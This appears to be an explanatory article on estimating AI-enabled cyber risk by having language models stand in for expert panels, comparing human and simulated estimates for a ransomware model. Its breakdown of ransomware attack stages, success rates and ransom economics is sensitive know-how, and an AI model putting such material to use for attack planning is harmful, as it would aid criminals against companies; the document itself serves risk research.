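# Using language models in place of expert panels to estimate AI risk from benchmark scores

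## What is being estimated, and why ask a language model?

AI risk modeling estimates how much harm people could do with an AI system, such as the yearly cost of the cyberattacks it would make possible. Some of the numbers come from crime statistics and industry surveys. Others concern situations nobody has observed, such as how often a criminal gang would get into a company's network if it had an AI of a given ability. These estimates usually come from a panel of human experts following a set procedure. Since 2025, researchers have tried asking the same questions of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They prompt several copies of a model to answer as different experts, then combine the answers. Most of this work is about cybercrime, where records are fairly good and there are many tests of what an AI can do.

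The method is meant to turn benchmark scores into estimates of real-world risk. AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks, and take precautions when the results cross some threshold. A benchmark score measures what an AI can do, but the harm that follows also depends on who gets hold of the AI, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, which includes many measurements of the model's abilities in biology but doesn't translate them into real-world risk. Without that translation, nobody can work out how far a safeguard lowers the risk or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and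 colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Both papers come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* reports on the 2025 pilot, a two-hour workshop with human experts. The methodology paper, from December 2025, sets out a general procedure. In the same month, SaferAI and a group of outside cybersecurity specialists published an application of that procedure, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It builds risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Later papers cite this nine-scenario study as Barrett et al.

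### A ransomware attack as a multiplication

A risk model is a chain of steps from an attacker's first move to the harm, with a number for each step. Each of those numbers is a parameter. The worked example in the nine-scenario study is a ransomware attack on a smallish company. About ten criminals with roughly $1 million in resources rent ransomware from a larger operation. They get into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web-facing software, copy the firm's files and encrypt the originals. Then they demand money for the decryption key and for keeping the stolen files private. The yearly harm from all such gangs is a product of four terms:

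yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues count each gang as one attacker and put the number of attackers at 10. They started from an estimated 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. They then multiplied by the share that go after small firms (40%), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that get in through software flaws (29%). For attempts per year, they considered three figures: 150 from the hours a ten-person gang can work, 350 from known numbers of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The 350 depends on an assumed success rate of about 10%, which is higher than the rate in the finished model. So even the part of the model that draws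 on records relies to a good extent on judgment.

The chance of success needs more work. To encrypt a company's files an attacker has to get through a series of steps, and failure at any one of them ends the attack. The overall chance is therefore the product of the chances of the steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Conditioning makes the estimator's job easier, because someone judging whether the gang can spread through a network can assume the gang is already inside with administrator rights. The researchers took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attacker behavior with 14 categories, and kept 11 of them for this attack. They treated scouting and preparing the tools as certain to succeed. They put the other nine at 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious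 code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for finding the valuable data and the backups, 65% for spreading to other machines, 90% for gathering the files, 90% for staying in contact with the malware, 85% for sending the files out and 80% for encrypting what is left. The product of these figures is 6.4%, even though none of them is below 50%.

About 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, bringing the damage per successful attack to about $0.8 million. The yearly total is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million from 128 successful attacks. This calculation uses only the best guess for each parameter. For their main results, the researchers gave each parameter a probability distribution, then repeatedly drew a value from each and multiplied the values together to get a spread of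 possible yearly losses.

All of these are baseline values. The baseline is a parameter's value when attackers get no useful help from AI, and uplift is the change from the baseline when they have an AI of a stated capability. If an AI raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 75%, the uplift would be 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.25. A knowledgeable reviewer can check a baseline against experience. To test this for the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, who objected to all three. But the panels have to estimate uplift, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI that does not exist yet.

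The parameters are either probabilities between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a step succeeds, or quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs or the dollars lost. In the nine-scenario study, the experts estimated uplift for six probabilities and four quantities. They skipped every step with a baseline of 85% or more because AI could add little there.

| Parameter | Kind | Baseline: best guess (5th to 95th percentile) | Benchmark used |
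|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Quantity | 10 (1 to 40) | BountyBench |
| Attempts per gang per year | Quantity | 200 (75 to 500) | BountyBench |
| Getting in | Probability | 60% (25 to 90%) | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | Probability | 50% (20 to 90%) | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | Probability | 70% (25 to 90%) | BountyBench |
| Spreading to other machines | Probability | 65% (50 to 80%) | Cybench |
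| Encrypting the data | Probability | 80% (60 to 90%) | Cybench |
| Getting the victim to pay | Probability | 30% (15 to 50%) | Cybench |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | Quantity | $165,000 ($50,000 to $400,000) | Cybench |
| Recovery cost | Quantity | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | Cybench |

The two kinds affect the total differently. If an AI made all five technical steps in the table certain, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to about 59%, a factor of nine, and could rise no further unless the other steps also became more likely. The number of gangs, however, could grow by any factor. Errors in the steps also multiply, so an estimator who is 10% too high on each of those five ends up about 60% too high on their product.

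Splitting a risk this finely is debatable. One could instead describe the AI to cybersecurity experts and ask them what yearly damage they expect. Their answers could allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and companies spending more on defense as losses mount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the methodology paper. Their model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though they would expect more gangs to try when success is more likely. They also warn that a detailed breakdown will miss some routes an expert would have considered when judging the whole risk, and that experts may each picture a different mechanism behind the same narrow step. But each question is easier to answer, and an analyst can trace the total back to its parts and see which step an AI changes most. The breakdown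 also makes it practical to compare people with language models, because it turns one large question into dozens of small ones that both can answer.

### The hardest-task question

How much AI raises the chance of a break-in depends on which AI is used. The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which researchers measure how well people do a task with and without a particular AI. Such studies are expensive, and each one covers a model that will soon be out of date. Benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model, so SaferAI's researchers used them to describe the AI. They looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two.

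Cybench consists of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a purpose-built program or server to find a hidden string of text. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering and exploiting software flaws. The measure of a task's difficulty is its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

BountyBench is closer to the work security professionals do. It contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, and the AI has to detect, exploit or patch them in the actual code. Its tasks have no dependable measure of difficulty, so for the nine-scenario study Murray and colleagues had a language model rank them in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

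Once the tasks are in order of difficulty, the researchers can ask the hardest-task question: if this is the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve, what is the value of this parameter? In the 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts this about a single parameter, the probability that a cybercrime group attacking a large corporation succeeds in creating malware, and told them the baseline was 25%. Experts wanted to know whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and several had answered on different assumptions.

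The methodology paper's version is more precise, defining "hardest" to mean that the AI solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and mostly fails at harder ones. Murray and colleagues also encourage the experts to think about what else an AI of that ability could probably do, not only about the skill the task involves. This matters because the task is sometimes a poor match for the parameter. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that a cryptography puzzle has little to do with ransom negotiations.

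The experts assume that the attackers have full use of the AI, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run a modified copy of a model with freely downloadable weights. Each estimate is therefore the attackers' chance of success once they have that access. The experts in the pilot were told to leave out the chance of getting access, which is a separate factor.

Experts answer the question for about five tasks per benchmark. In the pilot, these tasks had first-solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. Plotting the parameter values against task difficulty and fitting a line through the points gives a curve from capability to parameter value. Experts need to produce this curve only once. When a new AI comes out, an analyst finds the hardest task it reliably solves and reads the value off the curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, solved 55% of the Cybench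 tasks its developer tried it on, and for the nine-scenario study Murray and colleagues converted that score to a task with a first-solve time of 43 minutes. The conversion is approximate because it ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty, while real models fail at some easy tasks and solve some hard ones.

### How experts give numbers

Expert elicitation means using structured procedures to get numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from experts. Nuclear engineers have relied on it for decades. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a US risk assessment of five nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

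The classic procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts receive the same briefing and write down their estimates and reasons alone. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they differ and the outliers' reasons. The experts use it to revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Working alone at first keeps the most senior or talkative person from setting everyone's starting point.

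SaferAI's human panels used a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the question and make a private first estimate, discuss the estimates as a group, and then make a second estimate alone. The organizers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning. It isn't meant to produce agreement, and an expert who remains unconvinced can keep an outlying number. In the nine-scenario study, the discussion was an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

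For each parameter at each capability level, an expert gives four answers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lies between those two. For the chance that an attacker gets in, the answers might be 70%, 55%, 85% and 80%. People asked for a range at a preset confidence level tend to make it too narrow. Under the IDEA protocol, experts choose the bounds first and then state their confidence in them, which reduces this overconfidence. The range expresses the expert's doubt about the parameter itself, not how much attacks differ from one another.

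### Fifty estimates, twice

All this takes a great deal of expert time. The ransomware model has ten parameters to estimate at five capability levels, so each expert must make 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers and a written reason, and the expert goes through all 50 again after the workshop. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. Few people know both, and of the 43 experts SaferAI approached for the nine-scenario study, nine agreed to take part.

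Those nine people covered one scenario. If the other eight are of similar size, a panel of nine would have to produce about 4,000 estimates per round to cover them all. SaferAI instead prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. The uplift figures for those eight scenarios come from the model, and one cybersecurity expert read through its estimates to catch implausible ones. Most of the headline results of the nine-scenario study therefore depend on how far such a simulated panel can be trusted.

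Before SaferAI, other researchers had run Delphi-style exercises with language models playing the experts, on subjects such as the future of work. The methodology paper draws on an earlier study that prompted language models with 50 short expert profiles. SaferAI used five profiles with more detail, most of them of cybersecurity specialists, to fill in its models of cyberattacks. In February 2026, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany published *Scalable Delphi*, which they have since revised. They set out to test whether language models' estimates are reliable, using SaferAI's human panels as one point of comparison. The two groups overlap, since Fritz also co-wrote the nine-scenario study.

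Lorenz and Fritz argue that language models are cheaper than expert panels and easier to consult again. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and its estimates reflect only the evidence available at the time. When the evidence changes, there is rarely money to bring the panel back. A panel of language models can answer again the same day, and an analyst can remove a piece of evidence, reword the question or swap in a different model to see which changes affect the estimate. The models have some knowledge of the subject because their training data includes threat reports, technical documentation and academic research, and language models have done fairly well at forecasting. Lorenz and Fritz also note that the models can give confident answers with little basis, and that nobody trains them specifically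 to reason about probabilities.

The two groups differ on how much the forecasting record counts. Murray and colleagues, in the nine-scenario study, describe estimating uplift as a type of forecasting, while Lorenz and Fritz treat it as a separate task. A forecast concerns an event that will or won't happen, so someone can score it afterwards. The chance that a certain kind of gang, with a certain kind of AI, gets into a certain kind of company is a rate under stated assumptions, and any single break-in is compatible with a wide range of rates. Lorenz and Fritz's description therefore fits the task better. This means that a good forecasting record is only indirect evidence that a language model's estimates are right, and the human estimates have no score either. If a language model and a human panel disagree about the ransomware scenario, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them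 is wrong.

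## What did human experts answer, and did they agree?

Two human panels have answered the hardest-task question, one in the 2025 pilot and one in the nine-scenario study. Researchers use their answers to judge whether a language model can stand in for cybersecurity experts. This makes sense only if the experts roughly agree with each other, and often they didn't. In the pilot, two groups gave very different estimates for the same tasks. The later panel agreed more closely on probabilities but differed widely on quantities.

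### The pilot

The pilot's scenario begins with a cybercrime group sending targeted phishing emails to a large US company in the S&P 500. The group gets in, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the malware step and assumed the phishing had worked. Murray and colleagues chose this step because writing malware is close to ordinary coding, which several benchmarks test. The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in an earlier study.

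The researchers invited 20 people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, from think tanks, universities, research labs and government bodies. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two more left halfway through. They excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers and two partial ones. One participant, Pierre-François Gimenez of the French research institute Inria, was also a co-author of the paper.

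The organizers split the experts into groups A and B, keeping colleagues apart. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a first estimate in a shared spreadsheet. They then looked at one another's entries, talked for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers kept answers from four experts in group A and three in group B for the first two tasks, and from one fewer in each group after that. The averages below come from the individual revised estimates, which Murray and colleagues published in full.

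| Hardest task the AI can solve | First-solve time | What the task involves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Finding data hidden in a malicious script | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Exploiting a memory error in a small program | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Getting past a filter on Python commands | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Breaking out of a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% |
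| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Getting past a web firewall to run code on a server | 72% | 38% |

Lorenz and Fritz later calculated that the gap between the groups averages 16.6 percentage points. It is negligible for the easiest task and reaches 34 points for the hardest. Group A estimated that an AI that could solve Frog WAF would nearly triple the attackers' chance of success, while group B estimated that it would raise that chance by about half. In a risk model that multiplies its steps together, using group A's number instead of group B's would almost double the estimated yearly harm.

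Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought the hardest tasks came close to real malware work. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles and said that developing real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Group B also said that few people know how to get the most out of a language model.

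The groups largely agreed on how hard the puzzles were, but disagreed about how much a solved puzzle reveals about an AI's usefulness to criminals. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap. One member of group B admitted being unable to solve Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, but still went no higher than 35%. Group A also recognized that puzzles differ from crime. One of its members noted that Network Tools uses a "toy" program and that an AI would do worse on more complex ones, but still settled on 45%. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag puzzles won't close the gap. They would prefer uplift studies, which measure something closer to the real task.

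Within each group, the final answers were very close. For Frog WAF, the three people in group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. Those two gave identical revised estimates on each of the last three tasks. Discussion clearly had some effect. On the first task, one member of group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. On the last, another wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a challenge is to whether it is "representative of a real network environment". It is hard to say whether the groups differed from the start or diverged through discussion, because their private first estimates were about 16 points apart by the second task, but each group had by then discussed the first task together.

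Agreement within a small group is weak evidence that the group is right. If only group B had met, the pilot's estimate for the hardest task would have been 38%, with no sign of disagreement. Pooling the groups doesn't solve the problem. The average of all five estimates is 58%, at least 12 points from any individual estimate. It would have been about 51% with two people from group A and three from group B, instead of three and two. Murray and colleagues reported that an AI able to solve all of Cybench would raise the chance of success to between 40% and 65%, a range that contains neither group's average for the hardest task.

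The pilot had other weaknesses, most of which its organizers acknowledge. Participants had only fifteen minutes per task. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Group A's estimate still fell slightly from Network Tools to Unbreakable, even though the first-solve time tripled. Two of its members suspected that Unbreakable was tedious, or that its first-solve time overstated its difficulty. Participants also asked how well the company defends itself, how good the average gang is at using language models, and how long the gang has to finish the job. Experts who assume different answers to these questions will give different estimates even if they agree completely about AI.

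### Nine experts on one ransomware attack

The nine-scenario study addressed several of these problems. It gave its experts weeks instead of minutes, and a detailed description of the gang and its victim. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people with a track record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies. Nine agreed to take part, and they made their estimates twice, before and after the workshop. The BountyBench tasks they considered involved flaws ranging from one that exposes files on a server to one that lets an attacker run any code there.

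Lorenz and Fritz have published some of the panel's answers. For an AI that could solve the hardest BountyBench task, the second-round medians were 30 gangs, up from a baseline of 10, and 400 attempts per gang per year, up from 200. Multiplying the two gives six times as many attacks as the baseline. The first-round averages for the same task were higher, at 52 gangs and 524 attempts, which would mean nearly 14 times as many attacks. Some of that difference may come from experts changing their minds between rounds, and some from a few very large answers, which raise an average much more than a median. Even for the easiest task, the first-round average was 22 gangs, more than double the baseline.

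The ransom question had a different problem. It was about the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000 at baseline, but the experts' worksheet gave the $550,000 average among victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human panel answered with the amount among payers, with medians rising from $550,000 for the easiest task to $750,000 for the hardest. Even when experts agree, an analyst has to know which average they had in mind before using their numbers, because the two differ by a factor of more than three.

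### Where the nine disagreed

The experts' uplift estimates varied far more for quantities than for probabilities. The spread in quantity estimates also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the spread in probability estimates stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that part of this growth reflects real doubt about how an AI that can solve very hard tasks would affect crime. They also point out that probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far experts can differ on them.

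The pilot's baseline was only 25%, which left plenty of room for disagreement, and its two groups did disagree. In the ransomware model, most of the baseline probabilities are between 50% and 80%. The exception is the 30% chance of getting the victim to pay, which was one of the probabilities the experts disagreed about most. The narrow spread on other steps may reflect the lack of room above the baseline more than shared knowledge.

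The experts disagreed as much about criminals and their victims as about AI. On the number of gangs, some argued that the main barrier to entry isn't technical. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, required a deposit of one bitcoin from gangs that wanted to join, and victims take a threat more seriously if they know the name behind it. Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware code instead of joining an established operation, or that existing gangs would turn to smaller companies. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI would speed up the slow technical work, but it was unclear whether gangs would want the attention that more attacks bring.

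For the technical steps, the experts' answers depended a lot on which gangs they had in mind, because an AI might help a weak gang a lot and a strong one very little. Helping weak gangs might raise the average chance of success, but by less if those gangs carry out fewer of the attacks. On gaining administrator rights, some experts argued that the outcome depends on how the victim has set up its systems, while others argued that most small companies have set theirs up badly. The experts agreed more about getting in. They thought an AI that could solve only the easier tasks would hardly help, while one that could solve the harder ones might bring the chance of success close to 100%.

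On ransom payments, experts disagreed about how far one ability implies another, as in the pilot, though here the puzzle and the real task were even less alike. Some said that earlier models that were good at coding tended to be good at writing and persuasion too, but that newer training methods have weakened the link, so an AI that excels at cryptography puzzles might be no better at negotiating. Others expected such an AI to find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or to help gangs whose English is poor.

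Discussion reduced the disagreement among the nine experts but did not end it. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread within the panel fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The experts' written reasons are of limited help in explaining the remaining disagreement, because the experts left 13% of the cells for reasons blank.

The remaining disagreement has a large effect on the estimated total. For each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and draw every parameter from that person's estimates. Suppose eight experts' answers imply yearly losses of $200 million and the ninth's imply $2 billion. The average is then $400 million, twice the figure implied by eight of the nine experts. The actual results are similarly skewed, with the human panel's average for total harm above the 75th percentile of its distribution. The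 extreme high values become more prominent as the assumed AI gets more capable.

### Did the experts know when they were outliers?

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. To see whether the nine experts gave wider plausible ranges when they were further from the group, Murray and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for each expert between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A rank correlation is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the most distant guesses and 0 if there is no relationship. The results ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, which is a strong one, with an average of 0.38.

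An expert can score low on this test without being overconfident. Someone who knows something the others don't should be far from the average and sure of the answer, and would score badly. Murray and colleagues similarly note that all nine experts could be far from the true value. The test measures how experts respond to disagreement, not how often their ranges contain the true value.

One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, although the question was how much AI would help the attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline, which would mean that experts don't always use the information they are given. Another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one parameter. This may have been carelessness or a considered view. Anyone who believes that ransom payments depend entirely on company policy should give the same number however capable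 the AI is.

### What a panel like this can certify

Nine people are too few to estimate the profession's median opinion precisely. If they were drawn at random from everyone qualified to answer, each would have an even chance of being above or below that median. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would miss the median only if at least eight of the nine fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 20/512, or about 4%. A 95% confidence interval for the median therefore has to cover all but the panel's lowest and highest answers. The pilot had only five complete responses, so even the full range for the hardest task, from 38% to 75%, gives only 94% confidence.

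Neither panel was a random sample. Murray and colleagues describe the nine participants as a convenience sample, meaning the people they could get. The 34 who didn't take part may have had less time or less faith in the exercise. The two panels may not be independent either, since three of the pilot's named participants later co-wrote the nine-scenario study.

A larger sample would give a better picture of expert opinion, but it wouldn't show whether that opinion is correct, because no data link benchmark scores to changes in, say, the number of ransomware gangs. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat the human estimates as a reference rather than as the truth.

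The panels are more useful for finding out what experts disagree about, which doesn't require their estimates to be accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists identifying such disagreements among the purposes of quantitative risk models. In the pilot, a 34-point gap came from disagreement over one question, whether success at puzzles carries over to real attacks. Researchers can study that question directly. In the ransomware panel, estimates of the number of gangs depended on whether experts thought a lack of technical skill is what keeps people out of the business.

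The experts' disagreement makes a close match between their answers and a language model's less impressive. A model that agrees with group A on the hardest task is 34 points away from group B. A model that always answered halfway between the groups would be about eight points from each on average, closer than the groups were to each other, without sharing either group's view of what the puzzles show.

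## How is a language model made to act as an expert panel?

SaferAI's procedure and Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi both use one language model to answer as several experts. SaferAI's procedure takes each simulated expert through a long series of fixed steps and stops after one round. Scalable Delphi prescribes less of the reasoning, but its experts revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's views.

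### SaferAI's procedure

The procedure has two stages, and Murray and colleagues print the prompts for both in the methodology paper. In the first stage, the model writes an analysis of the benchmark task, because benchmarks often describe a task in a sentence or a short paragraph, which is too little to judge what an AI that can solve it could do for a criminal. The model breaks the task into steps, lists the skills they need, and judges the difficulty using figures such as the first-solve time. It then describes what else an AI of that ability could probably do and what it still couldn't do. The model must also name the simplest problems the AI would still fail at, which keeps it from describing an AI that can do everything.

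The second prompt contains this analysis, along with descriptions of the attackers, the victim and the step of the attack. It poses the hardest-task question and asks for an average over many attempts, because attackers differ in skill and victims in their defenses. The model then works through five steps:

1. It restates what solving the task implies about the AI, and may reject parts of the earlier analysis.
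2. It sets a lowest and a highest plausible value. For the lowest, it assumes that the AI's skill hardly carries over to real attacks and that its mistakes may even cost the attackers some successes. For the highest, it assumes that the skill carries over well.
3. It weighs the arguments and settles on a draft estimate.
4. It criticizes the draft. If the baseline is 60% and the draft is 75%, the model has to consider whether attackers would really succeed 1.25 times as often, whether 15 points is a reasonable gain from this AI, and whether 75% is believable in itself. It can still change anything at this point.
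5. It gives a final estimate, the lowest and highest plausible values, its confidence that the true average lies between them, and a short rationale.

The output therefore has the same form as a human expert's answer under the IDEA protocol.

The prompts also steer the model's answers. The opening instructions describe the model as a world-class expert who has been overconfident in the past, and tell it not to stick to round numbers. The second prompt adds that people need time to fix an AI's errors and may miss some, which makes failure more likely. It also tells the model that a poor match between the benchmark task and the attack step should make the estimate less certain, but not necessarily lower. This advice is sensible, and human experts get some guidance too. But telling the model that AI errors hold attackers back hints at the answer, so a low estimate may partly reflect the wording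 of the prompt.

The opening instructions end with a persona, a description of the expert the model should act as. SaferAI had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, write these profiles. Each includes a job title, a focus, a background, a type of knowledge, a character trait and an approach to problems. The methodology paper's example is a "red team operator", someone who attacks an organization's systems with its permission to test them. This expert has led such tests at Fortune 500 companies, cares about stealth, and judges methods by how often they work in practice. The earlier study used 50 short profiles from a wide range of fields, including macroeconomics. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates, and getting 50 answers to each question would have cost too much and taken too long, so it used fewer profiles and relied on their detail for variety.

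Chance also adds some variety to the answers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely candidates. Near zero, it gives almost the same answer every time. SaferAI used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Each persona answers once, and the panel's estimate is the arithmetic mean of the five answers. For example, answers of 66%, 70%, 72%, 75% and 77% would give an estimate of 72%. With only one answer per persona, nobody can tell whether two answers differ because of the personas' profiles or by chance.

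To simulate the total harm, the researchers also need a probability distribution for each expert, human or simulated. For probabilities, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the expert's best guess and range. For quantities, they use a related curve called the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a peak at the best guess m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

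The researchers choose a and b so the curve matches the range and confidence the expert gave. With a best guess of 30 gangs and limits of 10 and 100, the curve's mean is about 38. A long upper tail therefore raises the expected harm even if the best guess stays the same.

For the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues tried a second round of estimates, found that it made no significant difference to quality, and dropped it. They note that most human Delphi studies do benefit from further rounds. One likely reason for the difference is that human experts learn facts from one another, while five copies of the same model start with the same knowledge.

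In the last step, the cybersecurity expert checks for implausible values. The test with falsified baselines suggests what such a review can catch. In that test, SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some numbers might be false, and the errors were large. The chance of running malicious code was given as 85% instead of 50%, of gaining administrator rights as 90% instead of 70%, and of gathering the files as 25% instead of 90%. The reviewer called the first two only "a little high". Someone reviewing the language model's estimates would probably notice an absurd value, but might well miss a whole set of estimates that are each ten points too low. Uplift values are also harder to review than baselines because reviewers lack experience to check them against.

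### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz follow the classic Delphi method more closely. The language model plays the facilitator as well as the experts, so people only have to define the question and supply the evidence. They write each expert's estimate as

p̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

Here p̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ is the estimate of expert j in round r, and M is the language model. Its inputs are the quantity in question (Q), the evidence (E), the expert's persona (πⱼ) and the feedback from the round before (F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾). There is no feedback in the first round. After the last round, R, the panel's estimate is the mean over all k experts:

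p̂ = (p̂₁⁽ᴿ⁾ + … + p̂ₖ⁽ᴿ⁾) / k

In the first round, the simulated experts all have the same M, Q and E in the formula, so only their personas and chance can make them disagree. Human experts also bring private knowledge, so each in effect has a different E.

Lorenz and Fritz used five experts and two rounds, so one question takes eleven calls to the model: five first estimates, one summary and five revisions. When they put the questions from the 2025 pilot to a language model, the five benchmark tasks took 55 calls.

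The panel consists of five personas adapted from SaferAI's: a defensive specialist with ten years of experience monitoring networks for attacks, a malware analyst from an anti-virus laboratory, an AI security researcher with a doctorate, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas vary the prompt because a model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to give closely bunched answers, which would understate the real uncertainty. They seem to have little effect on the average forecast, though, as replacing all five with identical forecasters changed it by about three percentage points or less.

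Each expert's system prompt describes the Delphi process, the attack scenario, the persona and the answer format. In the pilot's scenario, it also includes the 25% baseline and an instruction to assume that the attackers have access to the AI. A second prompt supplies the evidence. In the pilot, this is the benchmark's own description of the task, and in the ransomware scenario, it is the human panel's worksheet. The expert replies with an estimate and a rationale. The mediator receives all the estimates and rationales without names and summarizes how far apart the estimates are and where the experts agree and disagree. It must not recommend a value. In the second round, each expert reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate with a brief justification.

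The designers can also choose whether to show the model its earlier answers, a choice they don't have with human experts. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but the answers may not fit together. Keeping the whole conversation makes the answers more consistent but lets early mistakes carry over. Lorenz and Fritz kept the conversation when they repeated the pilot, because its human participants had also worked through the tasks in order.

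| | SaferAI | Scalable Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Analysis of the benchmark task | Separate prompt before the estimate | None |
| Reasoning | Five fixed steps, including self-criticism | Left to the model |
| Rounds | One | Two, with a mediator's summary in between |
| Main measure of uncertainty | Each expert's own plausible range | Disagreement between the experts |
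| Combining the estimates | Mean | Mean |
| Human check of the results | One cybersecurity expert | None |

Some of these differences come from what each group needed. SaferAI had eight risk models to fill in and no human estimates for them, so it had good reason to add a human check. Lorenz and Fritz wanted to test how well a language model does without help, so a reviewer's corrections would have spoiled the test.

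### One ransom estimate from start to finish

Lorenz and Fritz describe in detail what happened to one parameter of the ransomware model, the size of the ransom. The run below uses Claude Opus 4.1 as the base model and Urgent, the easiest of the five Cybench tasks, as the benchmark task.

The experts begin with the human panel's worksheet. The question is about all successful attacks, but the worksheet gives the average for only the victims who pay, $550,000, along with the 30% payment rate. An expert can therefore start from $550,000, as the human panel did, or multiply the two figures and start from $165,000.

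In the first round, four of the five experts start from $165,000 and estimate $170,000, $170,000, $175,000 and $180,000. The fifth, persona A, starts from $550,000 and estimates $575,000. All five expect the AI to raise the ransom by between 3% and 9% from their own starting points. They agree about the AI's effect, and persona A's estimate is much higher only because it interprets the question differently.

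The experts multiplied the two figures in their private reasoning, which the mediator does not have access to. In their written rationales, they mention only small improvements, such as slightly better identification of valuable data. The mediator therefore reports a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and adds that one expert's estimate is notably higher than the rest.

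In the second round, persona A lowered its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The new estimate fits neither reading of the question. If the other four kept their estimates, the panel's mean fell from $254,000 to $194,000, while its median stayed at $175,000. The feedback was anonymous, but the numbers alone were enough to make an expert with a different reading of the question move toward the others' estimates.

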